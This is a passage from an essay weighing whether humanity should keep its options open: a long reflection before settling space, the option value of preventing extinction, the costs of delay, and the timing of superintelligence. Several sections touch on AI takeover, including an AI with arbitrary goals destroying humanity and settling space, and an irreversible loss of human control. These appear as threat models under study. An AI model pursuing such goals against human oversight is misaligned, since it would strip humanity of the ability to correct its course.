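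How serious the paradox is depends on the odds. Suppose that without an enforcing authority there is a 30 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that the authority would cut this to 5 per cent unless it became a permanent tyranny itself. If it had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent, so humanity would be safer with the authority. That would no longer be true if the authority's own chance of becoming a tyranny exceeded about 26 per cent. Nobody can estimate these figures with much confidence, but the example shows why narrow powers and a fixed term, which are meant to keep that chance low, matter so much.

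MacAskill proposes locking in a procedure instead of an outcome. His model is the convention that drafted the United States Constitution, which he credits with fixing a process of deliberation while leaving room for experiment. The convention also fixed some outcomes. The Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress stop the import of slaves, and it still forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The delegates needed such guarantees to reach agreement, and a global convention might need them too.

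### Whether safety can come first

Stocker objects that humanity couldn't become safe without first making some of the choices it was supposed to reflect on. It might need a world government or a single dominant power, for instance, to remove the danger of nuclear war. MacAskill suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence before the reflection, but whether to do so is one of the main things they would want to reflect on. Longer lifespans might make people more willing to wait, since they could live to see the results, but whether to extend lives is also a question for the reflection.

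Ord concedes that a strict sequence, with every danger removed before reflection begins, is a simplification. He still thinks humanity should deal with its present dangers and build good defences against new ones before it reflects. He expects further traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he worries less about a bad start because he does not want a formal structure that could preserve one. Dai would reverse the order. He thinks humanity can be secure only once people's flaws are largely corrected, since flawed people might end the process early out of overconfidence or take an irreversible wrong turn.

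If Dai is right, safety and reflection have to develop together. Some safety measures leave more room for reflection than others. A treaty that expires after twenty years gives its members a chance to reconsider, whereas a global hegemon may never give up its power. Stocker's objection is therefore strongest where only a permanent measure would work. Nuclear weapons may not be such a case, since arms control can reduce the danger without abolishing national governments. But it can't reduce the risk to almost zero, the level MacAskill originally described.

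### Who deliberates and when they stop

MacAskill's ten billion participants would include nearly everyone alive, but someone would still have to set the agenda and count the votes. He wants power to be widely distributed but leaves open how much should go to AI systems or to representatives of future generations. He told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow when AI systems begin to take over AI research, and that countries should then hold an international convention. A panel of eminent researchers, perhaps with some sceptics, could judge when AI had reached that point. He opposes pausing the training of new models now, partly because it would let less scrupulous developers catch up.

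MacAskill thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that a coalition of several is unlikely to have all its members do so. If five democracies each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the probability of all five becoming authoritarian would be only 0.03 per cent. However, three might be enough to control the coalition, and the probability of at least three becoming authoritarian would be about 6 per cent. A shared cause, such as an AI system that helps every government watch its citizens, would raise that probability.

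Deciding when to stop is just as hard. A fixed time limit is simple, but nobody knows in advance how long reflection will take. MacAskill has suggested that a global convention might keep extending itself as its members discovered more questions to settle first. This would prevent a premature decision, but the members might also extend it to keep their jobs. It might be better to stop once people no longer change their minds, but that also happens when an orthodoxy has silenced its critics. London and Mohseni's rule is to continue only while the expected gain from the next round exceeds the value of the time it takes. This requires an estimate of the gain, and people who disagree about values will disagree about the estimate.

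It would help to decide in advance what happens if people never agree. They could divide the galaxy among the main moral views, or vote under rules chosen before anyone knew who would win. The reflection could also end on a set date unless a large majority renewed it, so that a small minority could not prolong it for ever. But if most people had come to prefer endless reflection, as Hanson fears, they would keep renewing it.

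### A ship for another star

Suppose that two thousand years into the reflection, ten thousand people ask to leave for a nearby star. They have built their own ship, they threaten nobody, and they think the debate has gone on long enough. Ord would postpone humanity's spread through the galaxy, so on a strict reading of his proposal they would have to stay.

They could fairly complain that others were using them. Stocker quotes the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who protested against treating living people as pillars holding up a floor for later generations to dance on. Under Nozick's framework, dissatisfied people are entitled to leave. But the settlers' children would grow up light years from any other community, so in practice they would lack the right to leave that their parents had used.

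The main argument for stopping the ship is that others might follow. Stocker points out that if the reward for exploring the galaxy first is large enough, each group has a reason to go before its rivals. Suppose leaving now is worth 10 to a group, and waiting is worth 20 if everyone else waits but nothing if somebody else leaves. With a hundred other groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is 63 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 7, so even a group that would prefer everyone to wait does better by leaving.

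Stocker concludes that if everybody knew it was rational to break the reflection, they would know it had no chance of being completed. That goes too far. If inspections cut each group's chance of leaving to 0.1 per cent, waiting would be worth about 18, and it would be rational to stay. The reflection can survive without altruism if people have good reason to trust each other not to leave.

The ship's speed partly determines how irreversible its departure is. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, it would take 420 years to reach a star 4.2 light years away. A ship twice as fast could leave almost 210 years later and still arrive first, so the people at home would have about two centuries to reconsider. If the settlers travelled at close to the speed of light, nobody could overtake them.

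What the settlers do on arrival matters even more. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so losing one would hardly affect humanity's options. But if the settlers built machines that copied themselves and spread to other systems, they could claim much of the galaxy before anyone had decided how to share it. The people at home might therefore let them go if they promised to travel slowly, settle only one system and build no such machines. The settlers might agree sincerely, but their descendants could break the promise, and if defenders have the advantage in space, no one could force them to keep it. An authority unwilling to take this risk would have to prevent every departure, including those of people who only wanted to be left alone.

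## Whether later generations would use the choice well

The people who inherit a choice may not want what the people who kept it open wanted, as the settlers' descendants might not. The fourth premise is that later generations would act on what deliberation had taught. Most of the dispute over this premise concerns human extinction, because extinction would end all later human choices.

### Survival as an option

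Bostrom argued in 2013 that our understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best things humanity could aim for. If so, there is "great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He thinks the best way to make a valuable future more likely is to ensure that later people have great powers and are inclined to use them wisely, which requires preventing any existential catastrophe.

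This idea seems to give even pessimists a reason to prevent extinction, which is irreversible. If humanity survives, its descendants can find out whether the future will contain more good than bad, so people who are unsure now whether it is worth saving can leave that question to them. If the future looks bad, those descendants can stop, for instance by deciding not to settle space.

Suppose the future has a 0.7 probability of being good, worth 100, and a 0.3 probability of being bad, worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The future's expected value is then 40. If the people in a bad future would always choose extinction, the expected value would rise to 70. That option matters even more to someone who gives a good future a probability of only 0.4. Without it, the expected value is −20, so on this calculation she has no reason to want humanity to survive. The option raises the expected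 value to 40.

### Who would be in charge of a bad future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that this option has some value but think it is fairly small. They consider only the possibility that later people will decide against settling space. To decide well, those people would need good enough values, a good enough understanding of what settlement would be like, enough unselfishness to give up the profits, and enough coordination to stop everyone else from going. Modest progress would not help if they still fell short on one of these. If they had an independent 70 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, they would have only a 24 per cent chance of meeting all four.

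The main objection is that the chance of later generations using the choice well probably depends on how bad the future is. If people who met all four requirements did settle space, they would probably do it fairly decently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values. Such agents would not stop. Indifference alone can do great damage. People developed factory farming because they wanted to eat meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect.

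They illustrate the objection with invented figures for the value of settling space. In their example, someone thinks good and indifferent rulers are equally likely. She also finds two moral views equally plausible, one concerned mainly with preventing harm and a balanced one that also values creating good things.

| | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
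| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

The average of the four outcomes is −3.75. Good rulers who discovered that the harm-focused view was right would call off the settlement, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent rulers also called off settlement whenever it was harmful, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. The option as people would actually use it is therefore worth less than a tenth of that.

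Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model that gives a less gloomy result. They assumed a 90 per cent chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found an option value of 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, being able to cancel every bad future would be worth about 0.22, so the successors in the model capture roughly a third of the possible gain. But the inputs are guesses, and the result depends on how often they assumed bad rulers would change course.

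*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes a similar objection from Lukas Gloor, made on behalf of people who think preventing terrible outcomes matters more than creating wonderful ones. Some effective altruists had told these people that if they thought the opposite view had even a small chance of being right, they should make preventing extinction a top priority and leave the moral question to their descendants. Gloor replied that this policy would prevent suffering only if wise and modest altruists ended up in control, and that if they did, most bad futures would already have been avoided. He expects most future suffering to result from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return, which it may be possible to prevent only beforehand.

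Gloor still gives option value some weight, because some danger might be left to reduce even after careful reflection, and our descendants might learn something that changes how we think about such dangers. He thinks these considerations make preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not overwhelmingly so.

The forum post concludes that we cannot rely on people in the worst futures to end them. If people in a bad future ended it only 5 per cent of the time, the expected value in the first illustration would rise from 40 to just 41.5, and the pessimist's from −20 to −17. She would consider survival worthwhile only if they ended it more than a third of the time.

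Even a much higher rate might not help much if the failures came in the worst cases. Suppose the 0.3 probability of a bad future consists of a 0.2 chance of one worth −25 and a 0.1 chance of one worth −250. The expected value is still 40. If people always ended the milder kind of bad future and never the worse kind, the option would work in two-thirds of bad futures but would raise the expected value only to 45, removing a sixth of the expected harm.

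A commenter on the forum post worries instead that careful and well-coordinated people might still choose something horrifying. They might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or severely punish anyone who dissented. The commenter compares them to machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paper clips, but which first hold a long reflection on whether to make the clips green or blue. On this view, keeping options open works best when whoever does so will also make the choice.

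This worry is strongest for someone whose moral views are both unusual and settled. Someone less certain should wonder whether people who disagreed with her after longer reflection had noticed something she missed. If anti-realists are right, however, there may have been nothing to notice, and she would have no reason to defer to them.

### When to trust successors with the decision

In Fisher's model the planner makes the later choice herself, so the value of preserving the land contains the term max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}, the better of the two uses once the planner knows the facts *θ*. Suppose her successors will choose instead, and let *d*ₛ(*θ*) be what they will do. Preserving the land is then worth

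*V*ₛ(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[*B*₂(*d*ₛ(*θ*), *θ*)].

If the successors share her aims, this equals *V*(0). If they don't, it may be lower than *V*\*(0), the value she would get by preserving the land and later choosing in ignorance, so the rule that learning never has negative value no longer holds. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, Rozendal (2019) concludes that the option value of preventing extinction is "neither clearly positive, nor big".

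The two-blueprint example shows how reliable successors have to be. Choosing plan A now is worth 64, because it is right with probability 0.6. Suppose waiting brings perfect knowledge at no cost, and the successors use it with probability *u*. If they fail to use it, they choose the wrong plan. Waiting is then worth

100*u* + 10(1 − *u*) = 10 + 90*u*,

which exceeds 64 only if *u* is above 0.6. The threshold is the same as the present generation's chance of being right, since either way somebody ends up with the right plan or the wrong one. A generation that was 95 per cent sure of plan A would want its successors to be at least 95 per cent reliable. If it was overconfident and should have been only 60 per cent sure, it would refuse to trust many successors who were more likely than itself to choose correctly.

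The threshold also depends on what would happen if our successors didn't use the new knowledge. If they adopted plan A, they would do no worse than we would, so any chance of their using the knowledge would justify waiting, provided the delay itself did no harm. If they picked a plan at random, waiting would be better only if *u* was above 0.2. If the result was a tyranny worth −200, *u* would have to be above 0.88.

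Distrust of later generations can become an argument for locking in one's own values. In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill notes that leaving the future open might seem morally reckless if a fascist regime could later take it over. But a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. The supporters of the Corwin Amendment also distrusted later generations, and they were right to expect that those generations would abolish slavery if they could. Even being sure that later generations will choose differently therefore doesn't justify lock-in without grounds for thinking that they will choose worse.

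### If another civilisation took our place

The illustration assumed that extinction would leave the universe empty and the choice unmade. But MacAskill's rough odds, given in the discussion of lock-in, imply about a 75 per cent chance that another species or aliens would replace us.

If the replacements were just like us, extinction would be worth 75 per cent of 40, or 30, and survival would be better by only 10. The effect on option value depends on whether the replacements could use the option too. If humans would always end a bad future but the replacements never would, survival would be worth 70 and extinction still 30, so the option would add the full 30 to the advantage of surviving. If the replacements would also always end a bad future, extinction would be worth 52.5, and the option would add only 7.5. So anyone who thinks humans are unusually capable of moral reflection has a reason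 to value human survival that MacAskill's odds hardly weaken.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a human future would probably be better than one shaped by whatever replaced us, at least by human standards, because what we would value on reflection likely depends partly on human culture and the human brain. This matters most to pessimists. Someone who expects a human future to have a value of −20 might expect −30 from a replacement. If extinction carried a 75 per cent chance of replacement, its expected value would then be −22.5, slightly worse than survival.

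However, that conclusion is fragile. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that aliens might care about things that seem neither good nor bad to us, which would make their civilisation close to worthless rather than terrible. If it were worth −5, extinction would be worth −3.75, and the pessimist would again prefer extinction to survival. They also mention that humans might be worse at coordinating than intelligent ants, for example. Some people who read a draft of their article expected that their own considered values would not depend on being human.

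The cause of extinction also matters. If an AI with arbitrary goals destroyed humanity, it would probably settle space itself, and might create vast numbers of digital minds for its own purposes without caring how they fared. The choice would then pass to the kind of agent critics of option value fear most.

### What defenders can reply

The critics mostly attack a simpler argument than Bostrom's. He wanted humanity not just to survive but to reach a state with much greater intelligence and judgement, a much greater ability to coordinate, and much better technology, without corrupting its values along the way. His definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent dystopia, so preventing such catastrophes means preventing many of the bad futures that the critics have in mind. This answers the charge that he overlooked bad rulers, but it also means that his argument supports preventing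 extinction only as one part of a larger task.

Defenders can add that an option can be very valuable even if it fails in the worst futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the option is worth more if our doubts about the future are mainly moral. Suppose someone is confident that good people will be in charge but thinks a crowded galaxy is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. Settling the galaxy without further thought is worth 0 on average. Letting good successors find out first, and settle it only if it is worth 100, is worth 50.

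Those successors would not have to share all her aims. If they devoted only a third of their resources to what she cares about, but greater knowledge let them use that third six times as effectively, they would still achieve twice as much of it as she could. They might also find better options than extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that we have a 20 per cent chance of learning, on reflection, that the universe already contains many beings or things that matter morally. Some of them might be suffering, and later people could help. Using further guesses about how people would spend their resources, Brauner and Grosse-Holz calculate that the suffering relieved could be up to twice as great as the suffering created. These figures are speculative, but extinction would remove the option of relieving suffering.

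The best reply is that the risk of bad rulers misusing the choice counts against waiting only if choosing now would keep them from power or limit what they could do. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that tyrants will take over and impose a future worth −100, whichever plan we had adopted. Choosing plan A now is then worth 0.7 × 64 − 30 = 14.8, while waiting for perfect knowledge is worth 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40. The risk of tyranny reduces the value of keeping the choice open from 36 to about 25, but waiting is still better. If adopting plan A would reliably keep the tyrants out, choosing now would be worth 64, and we should not wait.

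The objection is so strong in the case of extinction because extinction would certainly rule out human tyrants. Few other irreversible choices offer such a guarantee. Dividing up the stars early, for example, would not stop a later conqueror unless defence had a lasting advantage. The critics do not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely, and the forum post rejects that conclusion. One commenter complained that the post's title could mislead readers into thinking that keeping options open never works, when the argument is only about preventing extinction.

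Defenders still have to accept that an option's worth depends on who will hold it. Suppose the first illustration also includes a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and people in a bad future would have a 5 per cent chance of ending it. The expected value is then 0.9 × 41.5, or about 37.4. Halving the extinction risk would add about 2.1. Raising the chance of ending a bad future from 5 to 25 per cent would add 5.4, and better institutions or motives could achieve this. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues on broader grounds against Bostrom's principle that people who care equally about all generations should make reducing existential risk their only priority. There are many other ways to influence the long-run future substantially, and ignoring them can lead to harmful decisions.

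Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is generally easier to prevent a particular disaster this century than to improve values in a way that lasts for millions of years. They also expect much of the work to serve both aims. Efforts to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic also reduce the risk of a catastrophe short of extinction, whose survivors might rebuild with worse values or rush to develop dangerous technology during an arms race. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of avoiding such catastrophes is about half that of avoiding extinction.

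## What waiting costs

Even a civilisation that trusted its successors could lose more by waiting than it gained. Waiting postpones whatever good the choice would do, and a catastrophe might come before anyone gets to choose. How much these losses matter depends largely on whether one counts everyone who might ever live or mainly people alive now.

### Empty galaxies

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives humanity forgoes for every second it delays settling space. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could sustain 10²⁵ simulated people and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lived for a century, roughly 10²⁹ lives would be lost for every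 second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, and still gets more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety should come far ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to call for the greatest possible haste, because a delay loses only part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe could lose all of it. If humanity could use the galaxies for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that time, which is as bad as raising the probability of never settling them by one percentage point. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The delays people could realistically cause are measured in years or decades.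 He thinks safety should take priority for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and on any view in which a large part of what is good adds up across people and does not depend much on when they live.

The expansion of the universe adds to the loss by carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach for each year it delays. In an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, Pablo (2023) gives a similar figure, perhaps a billionth of all attainable value per decade. At Ord's rate, humanity would lose one part in 500,000 if it reflected for ten thousand years.

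Ord has since questioned whether speeding up progress in general gains even this much. If humanity reached every stage of its history a year sooner but also ended a year sooner, people would spend no longer at the best stages. Faster progress adds a year only if something independent of progress, such as the ageing of the stars, fixes when humanity ends. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to assume this.

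### The people alive now

*Astronomical Waste* also considers a person-affecting view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and we have no duty to create more. On this view, extinction would be bad because each living person would lose about 40 years of life on average, a loss Bostrom compared to those from poverty and disease. But some people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy far better technology, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before that technology arrives.

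*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this to artificial intelligence. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who might die on the table but will die of the disease if she does nothing. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents often use, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

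He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence shared human goals, it could devise treatments that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today had a probability *x* of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy as long as

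(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or as long as *x* was below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, it would fall to 33 per cent.

People could also launch later, after making the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and declines at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

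*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. Roughly speaking, people should go on waiting while another year lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these results.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
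|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | none | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3.4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1 per cent |

Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves neither too fast nor too slowly. If it improves slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves quickly, a short wait is enough.

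Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, can lengthen or shorten the best wait. In the case with a 10 per cent yearly reduction, a discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens it from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life no longer seem worth such a gamble now. But if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the same discount rate would shorten the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because impatient people would want the better life sooner.

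Safety probably won't improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the system they are about to deploy. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown. He sums up the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach the capability for artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

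He also models developers who test the system without knowing at first whether it has a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Like Arrow and Fisher's planner, who learned about the forest before choosing, they gain by learning before they decide, provided they are willing to act on the results.

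That proviso also applies to the advice to pause late. A company that has raced to the threshold may be the least able to stop there. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says any lead at present is a few months, so such a pause might end before most of the rapid safety progress he hopes for has happened.

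Longer pauses need governments, and Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Work might move to less careful countries or to military projects exempt from the ban. Computing hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced abruptly when the ban ended. The enforcers might become oppressive, or the pause might never end, as Hanson feared of the long reflection. Bostrom suggests how a pause could become endless even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may find it in its own interest to wait a few more decades.

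### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations from his calculations, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He adds that the calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that these disclaimers let Bostrom publicise a reckless conclusion and then disown it when challenged. Bostrom's paper shocked Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whom Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk had strongly influenced. The paper is less surprising given that Bostrom had already argued in his 2003 essay that a person-affecting view favours speed. He can work out what a view implies without holding it. But policymakers are more likely to remember the comparison with surgery than the limits on what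 it covers.

Häggström's other objections apply even if only existing people count. Many existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, and argues that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly balances young people's wish to save their grandparents. But this argument leaves out people, such as Häggström, who care about generations not yet born.

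Even moderate concern of this kind can justify a much longer wait. In the case where the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting 20 years instead of the 9.4 that Bostrom's formula recommends would reduce a person's life expectancy by about 11 per cent, but it would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 6 per cent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of her expected years for humanity's future would therefore wait about twice as long as the formula recommends.

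Häggström also complains that Bostrom ignores consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon who thinks an operation worthwhile still has to ask the patient. Bostrom's calculation treats humanity as one patient with an average life expectancy. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, but a failed launch would also kill the people who would have refused it.

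### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

People who care mostly about distant generations need not worry about a few decades of lost benefits, but they must consider whether humanity would survive the wait. How a slower pace affects survival depends on the type of risk. Some risks accumulate over time. For example, while countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, each year brings another chance of war. Other risks arise once, during the transition to a new technology whose properties nobody yet knows.

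*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Slowing down lets the risk from systems already in use accumulate for longer, and it doesn't change the risk of each step to a stronger system unless researchers use the time to make the step safer. Gan considers a scenario in which a company developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. If the company first put all its computing power into safety research and then followed the same path up to a year late, the chance would fall to 8 per cent, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get over five years. The scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured; if the research achieved nothing, the delay would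 only add risk.

Where risk accumulates, faster growth may be safer. This is the argument of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe, *δ*(*A*), depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level adds to the cumulative risk, *X*, according to how dangerous it is and how long humanity stays there:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*,

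where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). Suppose humanity has to live through a century with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year before it reaches safe technology. *X* is then 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. If people went through the same stages twice as fast, it would be 78 per cent. If they stopped where they were, the danger would never end and would eventually destroy them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about going back to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

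The basic model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. An extended version supplies one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk may then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would bring the safer, richer period closer.

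This reasoning applies to speeding up technology as a whole, not to speeding up one dangerous part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)² at time *t*, as safety measures improve at their own pace. If dangerous technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. An AI race that left safety research behind would be closer to this example than to balanced growth.

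The argument for speed is also weaker for risks that come once, such as the risk from performing a dangerous experiment. If each experiment is equally risky whenever people perform it, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping for good would avoid the risk from later ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, in a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth increases the total risk if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous. For example, if the yearly risk rises with the square of the number of experiments a year, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk but only halves the time, so the total doubles. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) weigh both sorts of risk and conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may be high.

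Critics doubt that any real decision-maker resembles the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses an earlier draft of their paper, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the draft treats policy as one collective decision by the whole world. Rival states might each prefer a safer world and still not make it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that risk might never come down if AI systems' values became locked in before people realised how dangerous further growth was. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase risk if policy fails badly enough. Their result therefore supports growth in countries that already regulate dangerous technology well much more than it supports a race between countries that don't trust each other.

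### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's exchange of one percentage point for ten million years assumes that a civilisation that survives will have a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows how much depends on this. Suppose every century of civilisation is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

In Thorstad's model, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries like the present one if the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a century, but only four if it is 20 per cent. Great danger therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction, because those who survive this century will probably die in one of the next few. Eliminating all risk this century would be worth no more than one extra century. People who believe that humanity is in great danger usually draw the opposite conclusion and make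 preventing extinction their priority.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, a one-point cut in this century's risk would be worth 0.01*v*/0.2, or 5 per cent of a century's value. That is five years of civilisation, whereas Bostrom would give up ten million years for the same cut. Even if life kept improving, so that each century's value grew with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, would be worth less than five present centuries.

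Safety most easily regains its high value if the danger is temporary, an assumption often called the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk were 20 per cent in this century and the next, and 0.1 per cent a century after that, cutting the risk now by one percentage point would be worth about eight centuries. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for it, but objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's earlier model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. In the later model, technology raises the risk directly and the planner has to offset it. This meets the objection as stated, but still assumes that the planner behaves sensibly.

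Thorstad's argument also makes long deliberation less attractive, because a civilisation that faces a 20 per cent risk every century has little time left to use better values. This further supports Ord's view that safety has to come before reflection.

### How long one can afford to wait

The two-blueprint example gives a rough limit on how much danger is acceptable while waiting. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and has probability *h* during the wait, and adopting either plan would end the danger. Choosing plan A now is worth 64, and waiting for perfect knowledge is worth 100(1 − *h*), so waiting is better if *h* is below 36 per cent. If waiting brings only a verdict that is right 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 82(1 − *h*) and is better only if *h* is below about 22 per cent.

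As with the risk of tyranny, the danger counts against waiting only to the extent that choosing now would reduce it. So advocates of haste need to show that acting now would make people safer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to do for growth.

We can convert these limits into years. The same calculation works for a person who will benefit only if she is alive when the choice is made, except that her death replaces extinction.

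| What might happen during the wait | Longest worthwhile wait for perfect knowledge | Longest worthwhile wait for an 80 per cent reliable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The individual's death, at 2.5 per cent a year | 18 years | 10 years |
| Existential catastrophe, at one in six a century | 245 years | 136 years |
| Existential catastrophe, at 0.1 per cent a century | 45,000 years | 25,000 years |

A person who cares equally about everyone who might ever live should use one of the lower rows. She loses almost nothing by waiting unless a catastrophe happens in the meantime. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that applies this outlook to the timing of AI, with risks to humanity in place of ordinary deaths. If other threats carried an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and AI began with a risk of 50 per cent that fell by a tenth each year, humanity would have the best chance of surviving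 by waiting about 38 years. For people concerned only with their own life expectancy, the best wait would be 9.4 years.

Delay does much more harm on person-affecting views, and more still if the worst off get priority, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least time to wait and the least to lose. It would do less harm on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. On that view, a failed launch would deprive the young of years that matter, while a successful one would give the old little of value. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which better medicine might remove.

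Delay also does less harm if people can get the benefits in some other way. Suppose that within five years, and without superintelligence, doctors found a treatment that cut the death rate by 90 per cent. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now. Similarly, delaying the settlement of the galaxy need not delay help for the hens and prisoners who may be victims of present moral errors, because people can reform farms and prisons now and correct the reforms later.

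## Gradual change and correctable change

Reforms of farms and prisons seem fairly safe because governments can make them step by step and look at the results. But gradual change is not always safer than rapid change, because a change can be either gradual or correctable without being both. A change is gradual if little happens in any one year. It is correctable if people can notice its errors and would then undo them without unbearable losses.

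| | Correctable | Not correctable |
|---|---|---|
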